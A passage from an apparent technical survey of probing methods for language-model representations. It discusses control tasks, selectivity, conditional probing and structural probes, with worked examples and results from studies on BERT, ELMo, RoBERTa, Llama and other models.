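Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points compared with 24.4 and 40.8. But it learned almost nothing from the random GPT-2, where always answering with the most common tag would have scored 12.58%. If its 74.48% accuracy on random labels had come from the method alone, prompting should have been able to learn those labels from the random GPT-2 too. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on both the representations and the probe.

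This is probably because trained representations make words easy to identify. To give *love* its random label, a probe must first recognise *love* from its vector. Hewitt and Liang use this to explain the difference between ELMo's layers, so it doesn't refute their method, but it means that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Comparing two classifiers on the same layer is still reasonable, but comparing layers or models is riskier because the ease of recognising words also changes. Prompting adds a further complication because the extra vectors affect the model's own processing, whereas a probe reads a finished vector.

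### Controls for sentences and reasoning steps

Control tasks suit tags because each word type appears many times. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of sentences. Aduah and Meyer had this problem with news topics and with names that span several words, so they compared those probes with probes trained on random networks instead.

Giving each example its own random label doesn't show how much of the accuracy belongs to the probe when the probe is tested on held-out examples. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, used this control with 191 multiple-choice questions. It reports selectivity above 25 points for one set of vectors and takes this as evidence that the probe's capacity wasn't responsible for the accuracy. But the training questions couldn't reveal a held-out question's random label, so even a probe with unlimited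 memory would score about 25% by guessing among four options. Selectivity here is therefore little more than accuracy minus chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control for sequences, swapping whole series of labels between them. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, control accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of chance (50%).

Holding out word types, as Datta and colleagues did with their letter-counting probes, has much the same effect as a control task that no probe can solve. For grammatical role, though, this would remove only part of the problem. A probe trained on *onion* and tested on *leek* can't have memorised *leek*, but it can still use the fact that a leek is a vegetable to predict the word's role.

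Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, based their controls on position instead of word identity. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out their reasoning on 25 tasks, saved the vector at each step, and inserted each vector into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled a vector "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" if it was not. Linear probes predicted these labels for new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

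Vectors from early in the reasoning were more likely to be recovering, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- **One random label per position.** Every vector at, say, position 40 gets the same label, whichever question it comes from. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of word types. The control probes averaged 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen.
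- **Real labels shuffled within each position.** If 30% of vectors at position 40 are recovering, 30% still are after the shuffle, but which ones is random. The control probes averaged 0.55 and 0.53.

The first control measures how well a probe can use position when position fully determines the label. The second keeps the actual relationship between position and success, so it measures how well a probe could do on the real task using position alone. Such a probe would not do very well. The real probes beat the second control on every task in both models, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, though the smallest lead was only 0.04, for Qwen on questions about causes.

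Neither control accounts for question difficulty. If most vectors from an easy question are recovering, a probe that detects easy questions will do better than chance at every position. Shuffling the labels between questions removes that advantage only from the control. Mehrafarin and Konstas ruled out the cue they had in mind, but a control built around one cue can't rule out others.

### A selective probe can still use a shortcut

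A probe can achieve high selectivity by using word meaning, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the target property. In real text, *chef*, *waiter* and *owner* all tend to be subjects, and a probe can use the fact that they all refer to people. The control task's random labels break this link between meaning and label. *Chef* might be "subject", *waiter* "object" and *owner* "subject", so detecting people no longer helps and control accuracy is low. Selectivity, which is real accuracy minus control accuracy, therefore counts everything the probe gained from word meaning as evidence that the representation encodes grammatical role.

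This invented case has two probes and uses the accuracies from the earlier worked example, in which 12% of nouns are atypical. One probe is linear and takes its input from an early layer of the language model. The other has a large hidden layer and takes its input from a later layer of the model.

| | Average (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity | Typical nouns (%) | Atypical nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
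| Linear probe, early layer | 88 | 60 | 28 | 97 | 20 |
| Large probe, later layer | 94 | 90 | 4 | 95 | 85 |

Judged by selectivity, the linear probe's result is far more trustworthy, but its 20% accuracy on atypical nouns shows that it mostly detects which nouns usually perform the action. The large probe could have memorised the usual role of nearly every noun, though it evidently didn't rely on that, since the usual role is the wrong answer for an atypical noun.

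Selectivity measures what a probe could do by memorising, and the split by typicality shows whether its answers followed the shortcut. Neither shows whether the large probe computed the role by combining simpler features, as in the earlier example of active and passive clauses. Repeating the split with a smaller probe on the same later layer would help test this. If the smaller probe's accuracy on atypical nouns stayed near 85%, there would be less reason to think the large probe had computed the role.

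Description length doesn't remove the problem either. With two equally common roles, transmitting a noun's role costs 1 bit without any information. A probe that quickly learns a cue that is right 88% of the time reduces this to about 0.53 bits, because

$$-0.88\log_2 0.88 - 0.12\log_2 0.12 \approx 0.53.$$

A shortcut that is easy to learn therefore gives a fairly short code.

A better test for this case, suggested by Mehrafarin and Konstas's second control, is to shuffle each noun's real labels among its own tokens. If *onion* is an object in nine out of ten sentences, it is still an object nine times out of ten after the shuffle, but in random sentences. A new probe trained on these labels can learn each noun's usual role but nothing about its role in a particular sentence, so it would score about 88% on either layer. The linear probe's selectivity would drop from 28 points to roughly zero,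 and the large probe's would be about 6. Those 6 points are still an average over all nouns, and only the split would show that the gain came from the atypical ones.

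## Baselines and conditional probing: what a layer adds to the words themselves

Shuffling a noun's labels among its own tokens shows how well a probe could do from the noun's usual role alone. Researchers more often estimate this by training a second probe on a simpler input, the baseline, and seeing how much worse it does. For questions about context, the baseline is usually the static embedding.

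### Subtracting the baseline

If $R$ is the vector from some layer and $B$ is the baseline, the ordinary comparison is

$$\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B),$$

where Perf is a probe's accuracy or another score. In Voita and Titov's experiments, for example, ELMo's layer 1 gets credit for the 3.8 points by which it beat layer 0 on part-of-speech tags.

Comparing a layer's probing accuracy with a baseline's shows what the layer adds if the layer keeps all the information in the baseline. If the layer gains some information and loses some, the loss cancels part of the measured gain. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a layer that encodes only the labels that a word's identity doesn't determine.

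An invented example shows how badly the subtraction can go wrong. Take 100 nouns, half of them subjects, of which 12 are atypical. The static embedding contains one useful number, which is +1 for words that are usually subjects and −1 for words that are usually objects. The layer also contains one useful number, which is +1 for an atypical subject, −1 for an atypical object and 0 for any typical noun. Linear probes would score as follows:

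| Input to the probe | Typical nouns right (of 88) | Atypical nouns right (of 12) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static embedding | 88 | 0 | 88% |
| Layer | 44 | 12 | 56% |
| Both | 88 | 12 | 100% |

A probe given only the layer has to guess on typical nouns and gets half of them right. The layer contains exactly the information the word lacks, but the ordinary comparison subtracts the embedding's accuracy from the layer's and gives 56 − 88 = −32 points, which makes the layer look much less informative than the word. A probe given both inputs can add three times the layer's number to the embedding's number, and the sign of the total is always right.

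Real transformer layers keep more information about the word than this, but that information usually becomes harder to decode after the first layers, so the same error can occur in a milder form.

### Giving the probe both

Conditional probing removes the penalty for what the layer has lost. It compares a probe that receives the baseline and the layer with one that receives only the baseline:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0]).$$

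The square brackets join the two vectors end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros that replaces the layer. In the invented example, the result is 100 − 88 = 12 points.

The result still depends on the kind of probe, as it did when only a probe with a hidden layer could identify who did the chopping. If the layer's number marked a noun as atypical but didn't indicate its role, and atypical subjects and objects were equally common, a linear probe trained in the usual way would stay at 88%. So a conditional score of zero doesn't show that the layer adds nothing.

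Hewitt and colleagues ground the method in a theory of usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, where $\mathcal{V}$ is a chosen family of probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about a label $T$ is the lowest average error that any probe in the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal V} \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(t \mid r)\big].$$

The conditional score, measured in bits, is then an estimate of

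$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R).$$

Conditional probing estimates $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R)$, which is how much the layer $R$ improves a probe's prediction of the label $T$ when the probe already has the word $B$. This can't be negative, because a probe with both inputs can always give the layer zero weight. The ordinary comparison estimates $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$, which can be negative. Subtracting the ordinary score from the conditional one leaves $H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R)$, which is how much the word still helps a probe that already has the layer. This difference therefore measures information about the label that has become harder for the probe to extract since the input.

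### Why Shannon information won't do

The blind spot disappears if we measure mutual information, which puts no limit on the probe. Pimentel and colleagues proved that subtracting the baseline and conditioning on it then give the same answer, as long as the vector determines the baseline, the way a contextual vector determines the word it represents.

But with perfect probes, the gain over the word measures the information that the whole sentence adds to the word, which is a property of English rather than the model. Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information ignores how hard the document is to decrypt. Decrypting the document creates information that a limited probe can use, and a model's layers can do the same for grammar.

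Pimentel and colleagues also ran the comparison with real probes, testing multilingual BERT on part-of-speech tags in 11 languages. Their baseline was fastText, a set of static word vectors trained separately for each language. BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. It gained 0.16 bits out of 3.61 in English and lost 0.13 bits in Turkish. A loss is impossible in theory, and they attributed it to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. They concluded that the field needed a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract information.

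These results depend heavily on the choice of baseline. For Basque, BERT was 0.06 bits worse than fastText but 0.44 bits better than a baseline that learned a vector for each word from the probe's own training data. The second baseline has no information about words missing from that data, while fastText was trained on a much larger collection of text. If the baseline is weak, the gain attributed to context can therefore include a good deal of information about the words themselves.

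### ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues tested five properties with linear probes, using the input layer as the baseline. These are the results for ELMo's two contextual layers, in bits:

| Property | Ordinary, layer 1 | Ordinary, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
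| Dependency label (such as subject) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 1 leads layer 2 on part of speech by 0.04 bits in the ordinary comparison, but by only 0.01 to 0.02 bits after conditioning. At least half of its lead came from the word's identity being easier to decode from layer 1, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. Layer 1 still leads after conditioning, so conditional probing doesn't support the selectivity results, which ranked layer 2 higher.

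Differences of 0.01 bits mean little here, though. For sentiment on layer 1, conditioning lowered the score from 0.18 to 0.17. In theory, conditioning cannot lower the score, so the drop must come from rounding or estimation error.

The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, which has 12 contextual layers. In the ordinary comparison, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the later layers. After conditioning, only the information already available from the word faded, while the information absent from the input layer persisted much deeper into the network. A researcher who saw only the ordinary comparison might have concluded that RoBERTa discards syntax as it computes meaning.

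Conditioning reduced the differences between RoBERTa's layers for dependency labels but changed nothing for named entities and sentiment. Scores with and without conditioning agree when the static embedding adds no useful information to the layer's, so the layers had apparently kept what was useful about the words for those two properties. The only way to tell whether a property's layer profile needs this correction is to run the conditional probe.

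### Still an average over all cases

Conditional probing and the split by typicality are both meant to discount what the word predicts, but conditional probing still gives one number for the whole dataset. Suppose 88% of nouns are typical, and a word-only probe is right on exactly those. We then add each of two layers to the probe in turn. With the first, accuracy is 95% on typical nouns and 85% on atypical ones. With the second, it is 100% and 48%. Both layers raise the average by 5.8 points, although with the second the probe is near chance on atypical nouns.

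A score measured in bits can rise even if no atypical noun changes from wrong to right. In an invented example, the word-only probe gives each noun's usual role a probability of 0.88, and the layer's information makes it certain that half of the nouns are typical. Among the other half, 24% are atypical, so the best probe now gives the usual role a probability of 0.76 and still gets every atypical noun wrong. The layer nevertheless adds 0.13 bits per noun, about a quarter of the 0.53 bits of uncertainty that remained when only the word was known.

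Measures for single instances could help. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) defines pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information, or PVI, as

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y),$$

where $g'$ predicts the label $y$ from the input $x$, and $g$ predicts it without any input. Averaging PVI over a dataset gives its usable information, but a single instance can have a negative value if the input misleads the predictor. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) notes that one can also average over a subset and compare subsets by difficulty. Typical and atypical nouns could be those subsets.

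To measure what a layer adds for each noun, we would give $g$ the word instead of an empty input. Researchers have already used conditional information to judge explanations. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (2023) describes REV, a metric for how much an explanation helps predict the label beyond what the input already provides.

Applied to the invented layer, the calculation gives:

| Nouns | Share | Probability of correct role, word only | Word and layer | Gain in bits |
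|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, and the layer shows it | 50% | 0.88 | 1.00 | +0.18 |
| Other typical nouns | 38% | 0.88 | 0.76 | −0.21 |
| Atypical nouns | 12% | 0.12 | 0.24 | +1.00 |

The breakdown is more informative than the average of 0.13, but it is easy to misread. Atypical nouns have by far the largest gain, one bit each, yet the probe still gets all of them wrong. If the correct role starts with a probability of 0.12, the gain must exceed $\log_2(0.5/0.12) \approx 2.06$ bits before the probe prefers that role. Per-instance measures therefore show how well the probe handles atypical cases only if one groups the cases and also checks whether the gain outweighs the misleading evidence from the word itself, which accuracy on atypical cases measures directly.

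### When the layer remembers the neighbours

A layer can add information to a word's vector without adding any grammar. In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes to predict a word's neighbours from that word's vector alone, out of 8,282 possible words. On BERT, the probe identified the next word 62.3% of the time at layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. For words two places away, accuracy peaked at 24.2%, at layer 6. At layer 0, accuracy was between 6% and 12% for all of these positions.

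Under the "context-only hypothesis", a probe may solve a grammatical task using only the identities of nearby words. A static-embedding baseline can't rule this out because it contains no information about a word's neighbours. A network with random weights does mix in that information, but a trained network may preserve it better, so a probe that does better on the trained network could still be relying on nearby words. The hypothesis would also explain part of the pipeline order. Part-of-speech tags depend mostly on adjacent words, which are easiest to recover from the lower layers, while broader tasks need more distant words, which are easiest to recover from slightly higher layers.

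In the study of subjects and objects, the shuffling test did not rule out one rule the probes might have used, that a noun just before a verb is its subject. A probe could apply this rule by reading the next word from the noun's vector. However, the next word was easiest to read at layer 3, while probes became accurate on atypical nouns only after the middle layers, which suggests that the rule is not the full explanation. Still, the probes may never have learned to use neighbouring words, because the noun's meaning was usually enough in training.

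Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that anyone can build an adequate baseline before fully understanding the model, which seems too pessimistic. Conditional probing allows any baseline, so $B$ could contain the static embeddings of both the word and its neighbours. If a layer still added a lot, a simple readout of nearby words couldn't explain the gain, although a more complicated combination of them could.

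The same study found that the better layer to probe can depend on the size of the training set. When the probe labeled the grammatical relation between two words, it did better on BERT's layer 0 than on layer 6 with up to 1,024 training examples, and better on layer 6 only with more. The layer-0 probe was quicker to learn the easiest relations, such as the one between *the* and its noun.

Vector length also mattered. ELMo's static vectors have 512 numbers and its contextual ones have 1,024. When the researchers doubled the static vectors by repeating them, which adds no information, the doubled vectors beat layer 1 with up to 2,048 examples. With all the data, doubling made almost no difference (72.9% against 72.7%), and layer 1 reached 85.7%. Conditional probing equalises the lengths by adding zeros to the baseline, but zeros can't speed up training as the repeated vectors apparently did.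 Replacing the zeros with a second copy of the baseline would be a stricter test when data are scarce.

### Test sets that reward memorising

Sometimes a weak baseline looks strong because the test set is easy. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets in the format behind the pipeline hypothesis, in which a probe labels one or two stretches of text. They checked how many test items a rule could solve by looking up the same item in the training data. The share was 90% to 98% for the three part-of-speech datasets and 3% for a dataset about relations between nouns.

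They then removed the items that the rule could solve and compared BERT with a copy that had random weights. On one part-of-speech dataset, a linear probe's accuracy fell from about 94% to 80% with the trained BERT, and from about 63% to 26% with the random one. The trained model's lead grew from 31 points to 54. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random models lost more accuracy than the trained ones.

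Ray Choudhury and Kalra attribute much of the earlier success of random networks to the test data, and suggest that description length may be unnecessary for datasets this large. Their filter resembles a split by typicality, with memorised labels as the cue, and the filtered results favour the trained model. But the remaining items include both new words, which have no memorised label, and words whose memorised label is misleading. Scoring the two groups separately would show whether BERT does better on words with misleading labels or only on new words.

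The filter did not help on every dataset, either. On one dataset, where the task was to decide whether two words are grammatically linked, a linear probe scored 64.5% with BERT and 63.1% with the random copy. A probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% with BERT and 80.1% with the random copy.

### What the prompt gives away

Probing studies from 2026 often try to predict a model's behaviour before it writes anything. A probe can do this by relying on the prompt alone, since some questions are likely to make almost any model refuse or make a mistake.

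Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave Llama 3.3 70B 100 requests with a mildly objectionable premise, such as a message in an unkind tone. The model asked for clarification on 42 and did something else on the other 58. A linear probe on the model's state just before it answered predicted whether it would ask for clarification, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of 0.866 at the best layer. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that had produced none of these responses. Ambiguous requests tend to prompt clarifying questions, and even the small model represents ambiguity.

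So about 22 of the 37 points above chance were available from another model's reading of the prompt. Jalal-Kamali argues that ambiguity alone doesn't explain the remaining 14 or so, but grants that the larger model may extract more detail from the prompts. The size of the margin is also quite uncertain because the sample is small. With 42 and 58 cases, the standard errors of the two scores are roughly 3.5 and 4.5 points.

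Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used features of the question instead of a second model. Kazei asked small models 784 factual questions and compared each probe with the best of four baselines, based respectively on the question's words, numerical text features, subject area, and intended difficulty. The most accurate probe, on Qwen3-1.7B, could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. It was also one of the least informative, because nearly all such questions named a year and text features alone reached 95.2%.

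When predicting whether the model would refuse or give a confident wrong answer, the probe beat the best baseline by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Its 2.2-point lead on Llama 3.2 3B was within the variation between test folds.

For predicting correct answers, the probe on Qwen beat the baseline by only 2.4 points over all questions. Kazei had included obscure questions about events before the cutoff, which break the usual link between an early date and a correct answer. On these questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. Leads of a point or two are suspect anyway, because the probe's score was the best of 29 layers, while the baseline's was the best of only four attempts.

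### Word lists and word meanings

A baseline that counts words can be too weak even if it sees the whole text. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, studied moral judgements in OLMo-2 1B, an open model with published training checkpoints. In the standard test, the sentences in a pair differ by one loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Late in the training period studied, probes averaged 0.96 accuracy across layers, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.86.

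A second set used milder words whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence, as in lying to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother. The word-counting classifier scored 0.63 on this set. The set's four types of sentence shared almost no contrast words. When trained on three types and tested on the fourth, the probe on the finished model scored 0.848 and the word-counting classifier 0.598. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model derives moral value from context.

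The comparison shows that the probe didn't memorise particular words, but the probe could still be relying on their meanings. A word-count baseline treats *humiliate* and *hurt* as unrelated, so learning about one doesn't help it with the other. Static embeddings would probably capture that both are unpleasant, which might be enough for a probe to generalise from one type of sentence to another. This wouldn't work for every pair, since replacing "hungry" with "wealthy" in a sentence about giving bread to a stranger doesn't add an unpleasant word. Averaged static embeddings would be a better baseline, and sentences in which a pleasant word makes the act worse, such as "She lied to protect the murderer", would serve as the atypical cases.

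### The baseline's own errors

Adding more features to a baseline doesn't necessarily make it stricter. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. The natural score is the probe's accuracy at separating suspect questions from new ones, minus the accuracy of a probe on surface features. In simulations where the model had seen none of the questions, a test based on this score raised false alarms 3% of the time with 96 surface features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 and the score rose.

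Braun then switched to comparing accuracy across layers, after subtracting a baseline profile computed from two groups of questions that were both new to the model. On real models, that baseline varied with the random choice of groups, and its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance distribution used for the test. Including this variation raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Most probing papers report a baseline as a single number, so their margins over it may be less certain than they look.

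## Long and deeply nested sentences in larger models

Most of the probes described so far label one word at a time. The structural probe recovers how all the words in a sentence connect, and researchers have used it to test how models larger than the base version of BERT represent long and nested sentences.

### Reading a tree from distances

A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", *chef* has a direct link to *was*, because it is the chef who has no food. *Store* comes just before *was*, but belongs to the description of the chef. Counting links along the tree gives a distance between any two words:

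| | chef | ran | to | store | was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **chef** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **store** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **was** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map that turns a model's vectors into points with these distances. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two words, the probe predicts their distance in the tree as

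$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $B$ is all that the probe learns. Training minimises the gap between predicted and true distances $d_T$ over every pair of words in every sentence $s$, where $|s|$ is the sentence's length:

$$\min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(w_i, w_j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \,\Big|.$$

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, but squaring also makes sense geometrically. If each link in the tree is a step of length 1, at right angles to all the others, the four steps from *was* to *store* give a squared distance of 4 by Pythagoras, as in the table. Any tree can be represented exactly this way in a space with enough dimensions.

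The researchers rebuild the tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, which joins all the words with the smallest total distance and no loops. The score is the share of true links that this tree contains. The score ignores the direction and type of each link, which makes the task much easier. Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, compared with more than a billion if links have directions and types.

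On newspaper text, Hewitt and Manning recovered 81.7% of links from layer 16 of BERT-large, a 24-layer version of BERT. Linking each word to the next one recovers 48.9%, so closeness is a shortcut cue for this task, and about half of the links are atypical because they join words that aren't neighbours. By the earlier formula, an average of 81.7% means that the probe recovers at least 64% of these atypical links. But it could still miss all of the longest ones without much effect on the average.

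### Distance, depth and interfering nouns

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, object that researchers have mostly given structural probes a single score over large collections of natural text. They trained probes on layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large, using English sentences from the web. They then split accuracy by the properties of each link, both on held-out web text and on 80,000 generated sentences:

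| Material added | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | "The mouse quickly and silently moves" | Distance from subject to verb, with no extra nouns |
| Prepositional phrases | "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves" | Distance and the number of interfering nouns |
| Clauses in the middle | "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves" | Depth and distance |
| Clauses at the end | "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves" | Depth, with distance constant |

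They used the structural probe and a variant called the Polar Probe, which the same group introduced in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024). The structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because the same words are linked in both sentences. The Polar Probe also learns to make links of the same type point in the same direction, so it can represent which noun is the subject.

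The distance between subject and verb lowered accuracy the most. In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of three words was enough to lower accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. These sentences contain no second noun that could be mistaken for the subject, and people find the short ones easy. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

A drop that large can come from fairly small errors in the predicted distances. In "The mouse quickly moves", the true distances are 1 between *mouse* and *moves*, 1 between *quickly* and *moves*, and 2 between *mouse* and *quickly*. If a probe predicts 1.6, 1.0 and 1.5, the minimum spanning tree links *mouse* to *quickly* and *quickly* to *moves*. The probe then misses the link between the subject and its verb, although no prediction is off by more than 0.6. The steep fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the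 information about the subject disappears after three words.

Depth, the number of links between a word and the top of the tree, also mattered. In the web text, links at depth 10 were about as hard for the trained probes as for an untrained baseline that measures distances between the model's raw vectors, so training helped little with these links. But very deep links tend to occur in long sentences, so this result doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of length.

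The generated sentences separate depth from distance better. When clauses came at the end, the distance from each subject to its verb stayed the same, and accuracy declined with depth but recovered for the last clause. When clauses came in the middle, accuracy was highest for the deepest pair, evidently because distance mattered more than depth. In the table's example, *mouse* and *moves* are nine words apart, *cat* and *chases* are five apart, and the deepest pair, *fox* and *protects*, are adjacent.

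A noun next to the verb caused the clearest errors. With just one prepositional phrase, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the Polar Probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. The problem was less severe in BERT-large, which makes sense because BERT can adjust the vectors of both *mouse* and *moves* to reflect their link. Mistral and Llama process text from left to right, like GPT-2, so they can adjust only the vector of *moves*.

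The probe made more errors when the interfering noun matched the subject in number. A probe could use verb agreement to find the subject in "The keys to the cabinet are big", where only *keys* agrees with the verb, but not in "The keys to the cabinets are big", where both nouns do. Making the verb disagree with its subject also increased errors, which fits this explanation.

Earlier, smaller tests looked more encouraging. In a 2019 blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt showed four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe on BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together, even when the verb was wrongly plural. It did make other mistakes, such as attaching *the* to a verb. The 2024 paper on the Polar Probe used 100 nested sentences and found that the main clause looked nearly the same however much text interrupted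 it. That comparison was largely visual, and the average position of each word can look right even if many individual trees are wrong.

Despite these failures, the probes did much better overall than the raw vectors or a baseline that predicts links from word distance plus some noise. Their performance also depends on the model's training. In the 2024 paper, the Polar Probe's AUROC for recognising links of the same type was 95% on trained models and 50% (chance) on a model with random weights.

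### The comparison with people

Diego-Simón and colleagues compared the probes' errors with findings in psychology. People also make more mistakes about which noun a verb agrees with when another noun comes between them, especially in ungrammatical sentences. The recovery at the last clause resembles the way people remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

But the researchers call the resemblance superficial, mainly because people easily understand "The mouse by the cat moves". Number also seems to affect people and the probe in opposite ways. People typically make agreement errors when the nearby noun differs in number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets are", whereas the probe did worse when the two nouns matched. The tasks also differ, since people choose a verb form and the probe reconstructs a tree.

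### Is the probe at fault, or the model?

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. The probes' training data contain disproportionately many links between neighbouring words, which could teach a probe to favour links between nearby words. The models might encode syntax in a way that no linear map can recover. Or they might not fully encode the structure of these sentences.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained structural probes on BERT-base and four other models and scored 42 types of link separately. In all five models, accuracy fell as the distance between linked words grew. Probes on later layers recovered long links better, even though every layer's probe had the same training sentences. This suggests that the difficulty depends partly on the representation, not only on the probes' training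 data.

This is a problem for testing a single layer. The 2025 study used layer 16 because the 2024 paper had found that overall accuracy peaked there in all three models. Overall accuracy depends heavily on short links, so the best layer on average may not be the best for long links. The reported losses in accuracy at long distances might be smaller in a later layer.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, report the share of layers at which an effect appears instead of choosing one layer. They compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" in 13 newer models. In every model, two contrasts they measured between *what* and the embedded subject peaked at different layers.

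Their results also show that a probe's distances reflect more than the number of links. The embedded subject and verb are one link apart in all three questions, but at a majority of layers in every model, the probes put them closer together in "he ate" and farther apart in "him to eat" than in the first question. The differences were only about 5% to 20% of the baseline distance, but a small change can alter the tree, as the *quickly* example shows.

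Distance also doesn't affect all links equally. Vigneaux and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed with distance for links between a verb and the clause it introduces, such as *think* and *needs* in "I think he needs cookies", even though these links cover a very wide range of distances. Across the 42 types of link, accuracy was lower when the head words varied more in meaning. This variety, together with the average distance and its spread, accounted for 74% of the differences between types. So the words do matter for a structural probe's accuracy, at least when one compares whole types of link.

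Probes can also do worse on more complex input when distance in the text doesn't indicate which items are related. Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B descriptions of family trees, metro maps and other networks. They then listed the people or places in a fixed order and probed the vectors from that list, so that related items weren't systematically closer together. The probes got worse as the networks grew, even though the researchers trained new ones for each size. For metro maps and for who did what to whom, adding two items cut the score for identifying relations by more than half. But larger networks can be arranged in many more ways, and the probes had a limited training set to learn from, so the lower scores don't show that the model had stopped representing the relations.

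### Why surprising words did little harm

Diego-Simón and colleagues also split accuracy by surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the text before it:

$$I(w_i) = -\log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

Word surprisal had little or no effect on the Polar Probe's accuracy in the web text. In generated sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly when the verb was more surprising and fell slightly when the subject was. A classifier trained to predict which links the probe would recover also relied mostly on distance and depth.

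This is compatible with the 2022 finding that unexpected subjects and objects mislead probes in early layers, because the 2025 accuracy scores counted only which words were linked. They ignored the direction and type of each link, although the Polar Probe represents both. "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" have the same links, since both nouns attach to *chopped*. A probe that always treats "onion" as an object can therefore still get every link right.

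Both studies found that probes do worse when a cue is misleading. The cue is word meaning for grammatical role, and how close the words are for links between words. "The mouse by the cat moves" is atypical because the noun nearest the verb, "cat", isn't its subject.

Surprisal doesn't measure typicality, since a rare word such as *sommelier* can be a typical subject. The model assigns a subject's surprisal before it reaches the verb, so surprisal can't reflect whether the noun is a plausible subject for that verb. Splitting nouns by surprisal therefore mixes typical and atypical ones.

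The choice of layer could also hide an effect. Layer 16 is halfway through Mistral and Llama and two-thirds of the way through BERT-large. In the 2022 study, probes became accurate on atypical nouns after the middle layers, so the models may already have resolved much of the conflict between word meaning and context by layer 16. Surprising words could still cause problems in earlier layers, which the 2025 study didn't test.

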